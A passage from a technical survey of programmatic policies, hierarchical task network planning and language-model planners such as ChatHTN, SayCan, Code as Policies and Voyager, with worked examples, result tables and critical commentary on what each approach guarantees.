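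Trivedi and colleagues ran a small test of the readability of programmatic policies, which papers often take for granted because the policies are short pieces of code. The three participants had programming experience but had never seen Karel or its language. They were given three flawed programs from LEAPS and half an hour for each. They could change up to five statements, and then tried again with a limit of three.

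| Task | Original reward | After 3 edits | After 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Being able to improve a program with a few edits is an advantage, because nobody could repair a neural network by changing five of its weights by hand. But the participants could watch the program run and see its reward after every edit, so they may have succeeded partly by trial and error. They had also practised with five edits before they tried three. The study measured whether people can improve a program, which they might do without being able to predict its behaviour in a new situation.

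The FourCorner program also shows that code written in a readable language can be strange. To place a marker in each corner, the program has Karel turn right more than twenty times in a row. Every four turns leave Karel facing the way it started, so most of them have no effect. The participants left them in and added a loop at the end that completed the task.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports a trade-off between readability and faithful imitation. A network had learned to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. After four rounds of imitation, the search found a short program that could do the same. By round 56, it had found one of 121 tokens that copied the network more closely, performed only slightly better and was much harder to understand. Even the short one takes some work:

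torque = x₁ × cos(exp(sign(x₃ − 1 + exp(x₂)²)))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle from upright, and x₃ is how fast it is turning. The sign function returns 1 or −1, except in the rare case of zero, so the expression around it equals either cos(e) ≈ −0.91 or cos(1/e) ≈ 0.93. The program therefore pushes against the tilt when x₃ + exp(x₂)² is more than 1, as it nearly always is near upright, and pushes with the tilt otherwise. A person would have written this as a conditional. Program length, which researchers often use as a proxy for readability, doesn't capture the difference between the two versions.

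### What the proofs cover

A short formula is also easier to reason about mathematically. Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property for their driving programs, one of which was smoothness. If the last few engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Rough arithmetic for the Aalborg program gives a maximum change of about 0.47, which is within this bound. The derivative term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006 ≈ 0.29, a switch of target adds 0.16 and the proportional term adds 0.02.

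The paper reports a similar bound of 0.11 for steering, but this doesn't fit either of the steering programs it prints. The one for Aalborg is

steering = 0.97 × (−position) + 0.05 × (sum of the last five errors) + 49.98 × (previous position − position)

If the car holds its position for a while and then drifts by 0.005 in a single step, the last term alone changes the steering by 0.25. Either the bound or the printed programs must contain a mistake. A reader can find this inconsistency with simple arithmetic, which is, in a way, a point in favour of programmatic policies.

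The other property was a limit on the outputs. Verma and colleagues gave 101.08 as the most extreme steering value, reached when the car jumps from one edge of the track to the other in one step. They acknowledged that the limit is of little use in this case because the simulator cuts off such values anyway.

Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the road. Proving that would require a mathematical model of the car and the track as well as the program. Still, an automatic theorem prover checked a smoothness property of one of PROPEL's programs in 0.49 seconds. No one could then prove these properties for the network, which had three layers of 600 units. Reluplex, a leading verification tool of the time, had been tried only on networks up to 300 units wide.

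Decision trees are an even simpler form of policy, in which a series of yes-or-no tests leads to an action. VIPER, a 2018 method by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, extracts a tree from a trained network by imitation, much as NDPS extracts a program. In PROPEL's tests on G-Track, VIPER's trees took 84 seconds per lap, compared with 79 for the network and 108 for NDPS. However, when PROPEL searched for trees instead of PID programs, the trees performed worse on new tracks. Trees also can't express loops, and VIPER earned 0.02 on Karel's staircase, where LEAPS earned 1.

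### Programs written by language models

A language model that can write Python removes much of the need for a special grammar and a procedure for searching it. The model proposes a program, a simulator scores it, and the best programs so far go into the next prompt. The designer now supplies knowledge mainly through the prompt.

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write a policy for LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. The policy was 59 lines long, with separate rules for high, middle and low altitude. Producing it took about 200 calls to GPT-4o and a million simulator steps, the same number of steps used to train a network for comparison.

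| Policy | Calls to the model | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | none | 214 | 60% |
| Program, detailed feedback, long search | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| Program, detailed feedback | about 45 | 66.6 | 40% |
| Program, FunSearch | about 45 | 9.1 | 22% |
| Program, Evolution of Heuristics | about 45 | 6.2 | 16% |

The program landed more often but did worse on average because its failures were severe. The difference in landings is weak evidence, since the search scored each program on ten episodes, and if the landing rates also come from ten, the program led by a single landing. The gap between the prompts is more informative. The detailed feedback included statistics on each attempt, descriptions of how the lander had failed and hints about the task, while the other two methods used simpler prompts.

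Language models are better at writing a controller's structure than at choosing its numbers. NDPS had already separated these tasks by listing templates and then tuning their constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera et al., 2025) applied the same idea to code from a small language model with 7 billion parameters. The system replaces every number in a program with a variable, then tries 100 rounds of random adjustments and keeps those that help. The tuning runs on ordinary processors while the model writes the next batch of programs, so it adds almost no time. The system used two consumer graphics cards.

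| Task | Reward, language model alone | Reward with tuned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged running robot | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, in simulation | 34 | 153 |

The largest improvements came on the four-legged robots, where the state has 36 numbers and the policy has to set 12 outputs at once.

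*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) addresses an industrial problem, hot steel rolling. A slab passes between rollers up to 25 times, and before each pass the controller decides how much to flatten it, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Nearly all of the 52 searches used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the simulator's code and notes on metallurgy in the prompt. The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand. A search of 30 rounds typically took 40 minutes and used 5.7 million input tokens and 129,000 output tokens.

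Only one search found that program, though. The median search ended with a score of 30.4, worse than the hand-written controller's, although some searches were very short. The best program also exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 times for the hand-written controller. The reward penalized these violations but did not rule them out.

Siboni and colleagues then automatically audited 174 programs from their searches and proved key safety properties for every one. These properties concern only the settings the controller chooses, so a program can satisfy them all and still overload the rollers. The audit also missed that the best program stalled and never finished the slab under operating conditions outside the range used in the search. The specification didn't require progress, and a stalled controller can easily stay within every limit on its settings.

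## Hierarchical task network planning, by hand and with language models

A programmatic policy chooses one action at a time, whereas a planner works out a whole sequence before the agent acts. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a designer helps the planner by writing rules, called methods, for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The planner applies these methods until only actions remain. The resulting hierarchy looks much like one of Dietterich's MAXQ task graphs, but an HTN planner relies on an accurate description of what every action does instead of learning from reward.

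### Tasks, operators and methods

A state is a set of facts, such as "the traveller is at home" and "the traveller has $20". A task is an activity for the agent to carry out, and it is either primitive (a single action) or compound. An operator describes an action by its precondition, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which are the facts the action removes from the state or adds to it.

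A compound task needs a method. Each method names the task it is for, a precondition on the current state, and a list of subtasks. Nau, Au and colleagues (2003), in *SHOP2*, compare methods to the standard operating procedures that people follow in a field. A task can have several methods, as `travel` does in this small example:

```
visit(museum)
    IF the museum is open
    THEN travel(home, museum), pay(10), enter(museum)

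travel(a, b)
    on foot:  IF b is at most 1 mile from a
              THEN walk(a, b)
    by taxi:  IF a taxi is waiting at a
              THEN ride-taxi(a, b), pay(2 + 2 × miles from a to b)
    by bus:   IF a bus runs from a to b
              THEN ride-bus(a, b), pay(3)
```

The remaining tasks are primitive. Walking or riding moves the traveller from a to b. The action `pay(x)` requires at least x dollars and subtracts x. The action `enter(museum)` requires only that she is at the museum.

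SHOP, a planner from 1999, plans tasks in the order in which the agent will carry them out, starting with the first task on its list. If the task is primitive and the operator's precondition holds, SHOP adds the action to the plan and updates the state. If the task is compound, SHOP picks a method whose precondition holds and puts the method's subtasks at the front of the list. When it cannot continue, it backtracks by returning to its last choice, restoring the state at that point and trying the next option. The plan is complete when the list is empty.

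Suppose the traveller has $20, the museum is open and five miles away, a taxi is waiting outside and there is a bus.

| Tasks still to do | State | What SHOP does |
|---|---|---|
| visit | home, $20 | Replaces `visit` with its three subtasks |
| travel, pay(10), enter | home, $20 | Rules out walking, because it is too far, and chooses the taxi |
| ride-taxi, pay(12), pay(10), enter | home, $20 | Adds the taxi ride to the plan |
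| pay(12), pay(10), enter | museum, $20 | Adds the fare |
| pay(10), enter | museum, $8 | Fails, because $8 won't buy a ticket, and backtracks to the choice of transport |
| travel, pay(10), enter | home, $20 | Chooses the bus |
| ride-bus, pay(3), pay(10), enter | home, $20 | Adds the bus ride |
| pay(3), pay(10), enter | museum, $20 | Adds the fare |
| pay(10), enter | museum, $17 | Adds the ticket |
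| enter | museum, $7 | Adds the entry and finishes |

The taxi was a bad choice even though every step of the taxi method worked. The designer could have made the method check that $10 would be left over, but then a general method for travelling would contain the price of a museum ticket. Backtracking lets her leave that price out of the method.

Because SHOP plans tasks in the order they will be executed, it tracks the exact state at each step, including how much money is left. Preconditions can therefore include arithmetic or call other programs.

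### Planning from goals alone

A classical planner gets the operators, the initial state and a goal, such as "the traveller is inside the museum". It has no methods and may combine the operators in any order. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10,000 sequences of four actions. SHOP tried only the two ways of getting to the museum that the methods allowed.

For the same reason, SHOP can't find a plan that its methods leave out. If the buses stop running, it reports failure, even though the traveller could take the taxi for four miles, pay $10, walk the last mile and spend her other $10 on the ticket. The operators permit this, but no method combines a taxi with a walk.

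A classical planner could find that plan, but with this goal it would be more likely to return `ride-taxi, enter`, which is shorter and omits payment to the driver and the museum. Only the methods include payment, so a designer who leaves out the methods has to put such rules into the operators or the goal.

Some requirements can't be expressed as a classical planning problem. Nau and colleagues point out that the solutions of a classical problem always form a regular set, the same limit that ordinary reward machines have. HTN methods can also describe nested patterns, such as leaving a maze by the path the agent took in.

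### From NOAH to SHOP2

HTN planning dates from the 1970s. Sacerdoti's NOAH planned the work of an apprentice mechanic, and Tate's Nonlin planned house building and turbine overhauls. These planners and many later ones could add steps to a plan out of execution order, so they had to reason about a partly unknown state.

Planning tasks in the order they will be executed came from applications. The best-known is Bridge Baron, which won the 1997 world championship of computer bridge with the help of an HTN planner for declarer play. The planner's methods were standard card-playing techniques such as the finesse, so it considered only lines of play that a bridge player would recognize. SHOP turned the approach into a general planner. The Naval Research Laboratory built SHOP into a system for planning civilian evacuations, with methods based on military doctrine.

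In SHOP, the subtasks of each method have a fixed order, and one task must finish before the next begins. A truck therefore can't collect a second parcel while delivering the first unless the designer writes a method for both together. SHOP2 removed this restriction by letting the planner interleave tasks. In one comparison, SHOP2 used a much simpler set of methods than SHOP, planned more efficiently and found plans of similar quality (Nau, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, *Total-Order Planning with Partially Ordered Subtasks*, 2001). The *SHOP3 Manual* describes a third major version.

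SHOP2 solved 899 of the 904 problems it attempted in the 2002 International Planning Competition, more than any other entrant. Its success was partly due to its hand-written methods, since the fully automated planners had only the operators. The runner-up, TLPlan, also used hand-written knowledge and solved 894. TLPlan's rules only describe situations to avoid, whereas SHOP2's methods describe what to try. The results are therefore clearer evidence for the value of expert knowledge than for the value of hierarchy.

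### Complexity

In the 1990s, Erol, Hendler and Nau showed that HTN planning is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. According to Nau and colleagues, HTN planning can express undecidable problems even if tasks and facts have no arguments.

The difficulty comes from combining recursion with interleaving. Recursive methods can act like grammar rules, with each finished sequence of actions spelling out a string. Suppose two tasks follow separate grammars, and facts in the state force them to take turns and match each other letter by letter. A plan then exists exactly when the two grammars have a string in common, and no algorithm can decide that for all pairs of context-free grammars.

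The question becomes decidable if the number of possible states is finite and any one of these restrictions holds:

- Every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, as in SHOP, and so does the initial task list. Tasks then can't interleave. An algorithm can record which end states each task can reach from each starting state, beginning with methods that contain only actions and working upward. The table has finitely many possible entries, so at some point nothing new appears.
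- No task can contain itself, directly or through its subtasks. Each task then has only finitely many decompositions.
- Each method has at most one compound subtask, which comes last, and the initial task list has the same form. The list of remaining tasks then can't grow without limit.

Even in these cases, finding an answer can take exponential time. SHOP's search may also run forever on a decidable problem, because it can keep applying a recursive method without ever trying the alternatives. If a designer uses SHOP's arithmetic freely, the number of states may also become infinite.

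### Writing and debugging the methods

SHOP's team wrote its domain descriptions for the 2000 planning competition by hand and made mistakes in two of them. SHOP returned incorrect plans in those two domains, and the judges disqualified it from both. Its designers had proved the planner sound, but this means only that every plan it returns is correct relative to the description it is given.

For SHOP2, Nau and colleagues wrote a program that translated the competition's official action definitions into operators. They still had to write the methods by hand, and report spending a great deal of effort on them. They also built a tracing tool that prints a message whenever the planner enters or leaves a chosen method.

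A missing method is harder to notice than a wrong one, because when SHOP finds no plan, the designer can't tell whether the problem is impossible or her library lacks a method it needs.

HTN methods are sometimes easy to write. Nau and colleagues found the transport domain they designed for the 2002 competition fairly simple to describe as an HTN, but rewriting it for classical planners took several months.

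### Language models as planners

A language model can write a plan without any methods. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 domains from the 2023 planning competition in *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning*. They asked Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a 2024 model, for a plan and its decomposition into subtasks, without any technique to improve its answers, and checked the output with the competition's official verifier.

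The model produced 190 plans in the right format, of which 25 were correct. It also produced 16 decompositions in the right format, but none was correct. The success rate for plans was about 4% using the paper's stated total of 614 problems, or about 5% using the sum of its rows, 534. Eighteen of the 25 correct plans were for Freecell, a solitaire card game on which PandaDealer, the competition's winning planner, had its lowest score.

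This baseline comes from a single attempt by an old model and provides little evidence about what current models can do. The results do show that producing a correct plan and producing a correct hierarchy are separate achievements.

### Whole HTN descriptions from a language model

A language model can instead write the operators and methods and leave the planning to a symbolic planner. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, tried this on 2,270 problems described in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated each description twice, once for a classical planner and once for an HTN planner.

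| | Classical description | HTN description |
|---|---|---|
| A program could parse the output | 757 (33.4%) | 903 (39.8%) |
| The planner could load the description | 461 (20.3%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (17.7%) | 17 (0.75%) |

Many of the HTN descriptions failed at parsing, before any planning began. The parser accepted 423 of 600 in one domain and none of 600 in another, so the results probably depend a lot on the template the model had to fill in. The gap between classical and HTN descriptions was larger after parsing, when the planner could load 61% of the parsed classical descriptions but only 3% of the parsed HTN ones. The English texts described the actions and the goal but not the subtasks, so the model had to invent the whole hierarchy.

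A solvable description can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the method for moving a block to the table leaves out the step of lifting it off the stack. The planner still finds a plan, but the plan is probably missing that step too. Comparing the plan with a reference plan can't show whether the description is correct, since a correct description may lead to a different plan and a faulty one may produce the same plan. Puerta-Merino and colleagues therefore counted only what the software could detect, which makes 0.75% an upper limit on the share of correct HTN descriptions.

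### Filling gaps with ChatHTN

ChatHTN keeps the hand-written methods and queries a language model only where they run out. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, describe it as an extension of a SHOP-style planner. If the planner reaches a compound task and no written method leads to a plan, it does the following:

1. It sends the model the task, the current state and all the operators, and requests a breakdown into steps.
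2. In a second query, it has the model match those steps to the exact names of the operators.
3. It puts the resulting actions at the front of the task list, followed by a verifier task.
4. It continues planning as usual.

In ordinary HTN planning, a compound task is defined only by its methods, so a task without methods has no definition to give the model. ChatHTN therefore requires the designer to state each compound task's precondition and effects. For transporting a package, the effect is that the package is at its destination. The verifier task has these effects as its precondition and has no effects of its own. The planner rejects the model's actions if they can't be carried out or don't produce the stated effects.

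Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound, in the sense that whenever it returns a plan, each task's stated effects hold when that task ends. A later task may still undo those effects.

The claim assumes that the operators describe the world correctly and that the stated effects include everything the designer cares about. Suppose that, in the museum example, the designer states the effect of `visit` as "the traveller is inside the museum" but forgets to write a method for the task. The model may suggest `ride-taxi, enter`. Both actions are possible and the traveller ends up inside, so the verifier accepts the plan even though she pays nobody. The designer would have to add the payments to the effects to prevent this.

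The planner also places a verifier after hand-written methods. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find this necessary. Their methods always produced correct plans on their own, but sometimes did not when combined with the model's suggestions.

ChatHTN is not complete, so it may miss a plan that exists. The model's suggestions sometimes sent it into endless loops, so the researchers made the planner give up whenever it reached the same task in the same state again.

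They tested ChatHTN with GPT-4-turbo on one typical problem each from package delivery, household chores, and search and rescue. They removed one method at a time, then all the methods for one task at a time, and allowed five attempts in each case. ChatHTN found a plan in every case, usually on the first attempt, but it needed all five after they removed one method for the top-level delivery task. When they made each problem unsolvable by deleting a necessary fact, the model still proposed actions, but the planner correctly returned no plan. Three problems are too few to estimate how often ChatHTN would succeed in general, but the soundness proof doesn't depend on its success rate.

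### Learning methods from the model's answers

The original ChatHTN forgets each answer, so rescuing a second survivor takes another query. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, turn each verified answer into a reusable method. The subtasks are the model's actions with variables in place of the names. The precondition comes from goal regression, which works backward through the actions:

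needed before = (needed after − facts the action adds) ∪ the action's precondition

For example, suppose the model moves a package from a to b by loading it onto a truck, driving and unloading:

| Moment | What must be true |
|---|---|
| After unloading | the package is at b |
| Before unloading | the package is in the truck, and the truck is at b |
| Before driving | the package is in the truck, the truck is at a, and a and b are in the same city |
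| Before loading | the package and the truck are at a, and a and b are in the same city |

The last row becomes the new method's precondition. It matches the hand-written method for truck transport in the ChatHTN paper.

The researchers removed methods one at a time from two domains and ran ten random problems three times for each missing method. With learning, the planner queried GPT-4-turbo less often and solved at least as many problems, since fewer queries meant fewer chances of a wrong answer. Success rates were low when the top-level method was missing, because GPT-4-turbo then had to write the entire plan at once, and successful delivery plans had about 50 to 80 actions.

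Each learned method was a fixed list of actions, so it couldn't contain a loop. For example, after the model rescued two survivors, the planner learned a method for rescuing exactly two.

ChatHTN+, a later version, lets the model use compound tasks in its answers, which makes recursive methods possible. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, found that ChatHTN+ often got stuck when it started without any methods. The model would suggest a decomposition that made sense for the current task but led to a dead end much later. The planner then had to backtrack step by step, making new queries along the way. With a limit of 30 queries, ChatHTN+ failed on medium and large problems in two of the four domains. These were a factory domain and a package delivery domain in which random words replaced the usual names,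 to keep the model from relying on prior knowledge about trucks.

The remedy was to practise first on small random problems. The model solves each one and marks which actions accomplish which subtask. A program checks each plan by simulating it, then cuts it into exercises and orders them from the simplest subtask to the whole problem. The planner learned most of the methods it needed from these exercises, whose states had at most 54 facts, and reused them on problems with up to 2,082. In the two easier domains, however, the practice required more output from the model than it saved.

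The researchers also had an expert choose the exercises. After that, the planner needed no queries during the tests in any domain. The expert didn't write any methods, but she still supplied knowledge of how the task divides through her choice of exercises.

### Search heuristics

In each of these systems a model contributes to the content of the plan. A model can also be used only to guide the planner's search. A heuristic guides search by estimating how many actions are still needed from a given point, so that the planner can explore the points with low estimates first. SHOP has no built-in heuristic and mostly relies on the order in which the designer lists the options. The winner of the 2020 HTN competition didn't use a heuristic either, but in 2023 planners with heuristics won every track in which subtasks have a fixed order.

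In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write heuristics in Python. The prompt contained the domain's operators and methods, two sample problems, and a heuristic for a different domain as an example. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or timed out on the domain's smallest problem.

One heuristic written by Claude Opus 4.6 is for Depots, a domain where crates have to go onto particular stacks. It adds four actions for every crate in the way (lift, load, unload and drop) and five for bringing a crate from another depot. If two crates are on the target and the needed crate is at another depot, the estimate is 2 × 4 + 5 = 13. TDG, a standard heuristic that works in any domain, assumes each remaining task will use the method with the fewest actions, regardless of the current state. In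 Depots, that is the method for a crate that is already in place, so TDG badly underestimates the number of actions needed.

The tests covered 180 problems from seven domains, with half an hour per problem. The first five rows below show results from the same planner, PyTrich. PANDA is a separate planner and the strongest available.

| Heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| TDG | 132 |
| LMCO, which counts unavoidable steps still ahead | 130 |
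| Generated, with the model and search algorithm fixed in advance for each domain | 143 |
| Generated by Claude Opus 4.6 | 148 |
| Generated, best of five models on each problem | 155 |
| PANDA with its best single heuristic | 153 |

Nobody could deploy the version that solved 155 problems, because it picks the best model after seeing the results. The version that solved 143 is more realistic, but it still counts the best result from the chosen model's heuristics on each problem, so a user would have to run several heuristics to match it. TDG and LMCO also had an advantage, because their scores count the best result from three search algorithms on each problem.

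A planner with a better heuristic expands fewer nodes, meaning it examines fewer partial plans. The best generated heuristics required fewer expansions than TDG on 107 of the 132 problems solved with both, and typically required 74% as many. The figure was 2% in Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, and 96% in Towers, where at most one method ever applies. With the model and algorithm fixed in advance, the generated heuristics required fewer expansions than TDG on only 54 of 132 problems, but they still solved more problems overall because they did better on the largest ones.

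Of 928 candidate programs, 563 passed a basic check of the code and 482 solved at least one problem. The most common mistake was giving the class the wrong constructor. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 failed the check in five of the six domains where the researchers tried them, so their results reflect trouble with the interface and are little evidence of how well they understood planning.

### What each arrangement guarantees

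A bad heuristic can't make a plan wrong, because the planner still builds every plan from the written methods and operators. PyTrich also never discards an option because of its estimate, even an infinite one. A bad heuristic can therefore only delay a solution, though the delay may keep the planner from finding one within a time limit.

| What the language model writes | What holds even if the model makes mistakes | What can still go wrong |
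|---|---|---|
| The plan, with no symbolic checker | Nothing | The actions may be impossible or miss the goal |
| The plan, with a verifier | Accepted plans obey the operators and reach the goal | The model may never write an acceptable plan |
| All the operators and methods | The plan is correct for the model's description | The description may be of a different task |
| Missing methods, in ChatHTN | Each task's stated effects hold when it ends | The plan may skip a step that only the methods required |
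| A heuristic | The plan follows the designer's methods | The search may run out of time |

If a language model writes only the heuristic, the planner can't get the traveller into the museum without a ticket, because the only method for `visit` includes paying for one. It also can't get her there when the buses stop running. ChatHTN might get her there by suggesting the taxi for four miles and a walk for the last mile, but it could also suggest that she leave the taxi without paying.

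## Language-model task plans for agents that act

An HTN planner needs an exact description of every action, which is hard to write for a robot in a real kitchen. A general language model can list subtasks without such a description. It assigns a probability to every continuation of a text, and its training text includes many recipes, manuals and descriptions of chores. If a prompt contains a few requests, each followed by numbered steps, and then a new request, the model continues with steps for the new one. The designer therefore doesn't have to write a separate list of subtasks for each task, which Andreas and colleagues did for their crafting game.

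The list may be useless to the robot, though. For a spilled drink, it may include using a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. Four systems from 2022 and 2023 connected the model's suggestions to what the agent could do or learn to do.

### Choosing a skill that will work here

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced SayCan, which controls a one-armed robot on wheels. The designers trained a library of skills, such as picking up a sponge, and wrote a short description of each. At every step, the program computes a score for each skill:

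score = P(description | instruction and steps so far) × P(success | current scene)

The first factor is the probability that the language model PaLM would continue the text with that description, so the model can only rank skills the robot has. The second factor is a value function from reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, so without discounting the expected return is the probability of success. The value function serves the same purpose as an operator's precondition, but the program learns it from experience.

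Suppose the request is for help with a spilled drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up a sponge that isn't there. SayCan chooses "find a sponge", carries it out and adds it to the text. With the sponge in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and be chosen next. The process ends when "done" has the highest score.

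The product also favours easy skills. If the right skill scores 0.6 but has a 10% chance of success, its product is 0.06, which is lower than the 0.095 for an irrelevant skill with a score of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and had three people judge each result. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and carried out 60%. Without the success estimates, it planned only 67% correctly in the mock kitchen, so the estimates cut planning failures in half. They helped most with instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it, where they raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%.

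Adding a skill to SayCan required only a policy, a description, a success estimate and an example in the prompt. After the researchers added drawer skills, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because the robot kept failing at the physical steps.

### Plans written as programs

SayCan can't move a can "a bit to the right" unless someone has trained a skill for it. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the plan is a Python program that calls functions for perception and control. The prompt lists the available functions and gives a few instructions with matching code. A model trained on code, Codex, then writes a program for each new instruction. For an instruction to keep moving the red block right until it is level with the blue bowl, the program might be:

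```
while get_pos('red block')[0] < get_pos('blue bowl')[0]:
    target = get_pos('red block') + [0.05, 0]
    put_first_on_second('red block', target)
```

The loop checks the block's position after each move of five centimetres, so the plan responds to what happens. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, Codex writes that function too. Writing the missing functions this way raised the share of correct solutions on 37 robotics programming problems from 81% to 95%.

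The main test used a simulated robot arm with coloured blocks and bowls, and ran each task 50 times. Liang and colleagues compared the programs with plans in plain English and with CLIPort, a robot policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The table shows success rates:

| Tasks | CLIPort | Plan in English | Plan as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar instructions and details | 79% | 86% | 97% |
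| Several steps, new details (such as colours) | 37% | 88% | 98% |
| Several steps, new instructions and details | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Geometric, familiar instructions and details | 97% | – | 89% |
| Geometric, new details | 0% | – | 73% |
| Geometric, new instructions and details | 0% | – | 62% |

The English planner could not attempt the geometric tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, because its steps could not specify coordinates. CLIPort was better only on geometric tasks like those in its training data. The researchers also ran programs on real robots but reported no success rates for those runs.

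The functions limit what a program can do. No perception function of the time could detect whether a movement was bumpy, so no program could respond to bumpiness. The model also had trouble with instructions much more complex than its examples, such as building a house from the blocks.

### A library of working programs

Code as Policies starts from the designer's functions, whereas Voyager builds up a library of its own. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Voyager repeats the following cycle:

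1. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's surroundings, possessions and past attempts, and proposes a task that is new but not too hard.
2. The system finds the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the task.
3. GPT-4 writes a program, which may call the stored ones.
4. The program runs in the game. Error messages and game feedback go into the next prompt, along with criticism from a second instance of GPT-4 that checks whether the task is complete.
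5. If the check succeeds, the program joins the library. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

Each stored program is in effect an option with a readable name, such as `craftStoneShovel`.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents tested. It made its first iron tool after 21 rounds on average, compared with 135 for AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs.

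Voyager's library helped less than the choice of tasks. In a new world, with four unfamiliar items to make and three attempts at each, Voyager succeeded all 12 times, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded 11 times, in 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT went from no successes to four when given Voyager's library. But when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's tasks with a random sequence, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items. Removing the check for success reduced the number by 73%.

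GPT-4 also made mistakes, both when proposing tasks and when checking whether they were done. It proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, and it sometimes failed to recognize that string in the player's inventory meant the player had beaten a spider.

### Proposing goals for a learner

A language model can also propose goals during training and leave the acting to a reinforcement learner. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, called this method ELLM. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. At each step, a caption describes what the agent can see, and Codex suggests goals such as chopping a tree. After the agent acts, a second caption describes what happened. The program converts the caption and the goals into embeddings and measures their similarity:

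reward = similarity to the closest goal, if it exceeds a threshold; otherwise 0

The agent earns nothing for a goal it has already reached in the same episode, so it can't collect one reward repeatedly.

About 65% of the goals Codex generated were sensible and achievable at the time. The rest made no sense, didn't suit the situation or broke the game's rules. Agents trained on Codex's goals unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty and about nine for agents given a hand-written list of valid goals and exact checks for success. Codex never generated the goal of making a wooden pickaxe, and an agent may never learn a skill that is missing from the generated goals.

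Hand-written goals beat generated ones in Crafter, but in Minecraft, Voyager's generated tasks beat a hand-written sequence. A likely reason is that the Minecraft sequence did not adapt to the player's situation, while the Crafter program offered only the hand-written goals that were possible at the time. The two experiments also used different models and agents, so they don't show whether people or language models write better goals.

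Du and colleagues then trained a new agent on the reward for each of seven Crafter tasks. In half of its exploratory moves, it took an action from the earlier agent's policy instead of a random one. Only agents that explored this way with ELLM's policy had some success on all seven tasks. The suggested goals affected only the new agent's exploration, so a bad suggestion could slow its learning but not change which policy was best. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (Hill, 2025) proposes having language models generate subgoals for robot soccer and gradually withdrawing them as the agents learn, but reports no experiments.

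### What the designer still supplies

In all four systems, the language model took over the list of subtasks. The designer still had to connect it to the world:

| System | What the language model supplies | What the designer supplies | How the system detects success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | choice of the next skill | trained skills, descriptions and success estimates | no separate check, though the next estimates reflect the new scene |
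| Code as Policies | a program | perception and control functions, example programs | tests inside the program |
| Voyager | tasks and programs | basic functions for controlling the player, and a text description of the game | a second instance of GPT-4 |
| ELLM | goals for training | captions of scenes and events | similarity between caption and goal |

The captions in ELLM came from the simulator's internal state, much like the perfect labelling functions in the early experiments with reward machines. With a captioner trained on about 1,750 labels, ELLM did worse but still fairly well. The captioner often reported achievements that hadn't happened.

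The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) calls this connection, physical grounding, the central bottleneck for robots, because code uses discrete symbols while a robot must handle continuous movement, contact and chance. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes successors to Code as Policies that monitor execution and revise the program as it runs. One compiles generated code into behaviour trees.

### Plan first, or act step by step?

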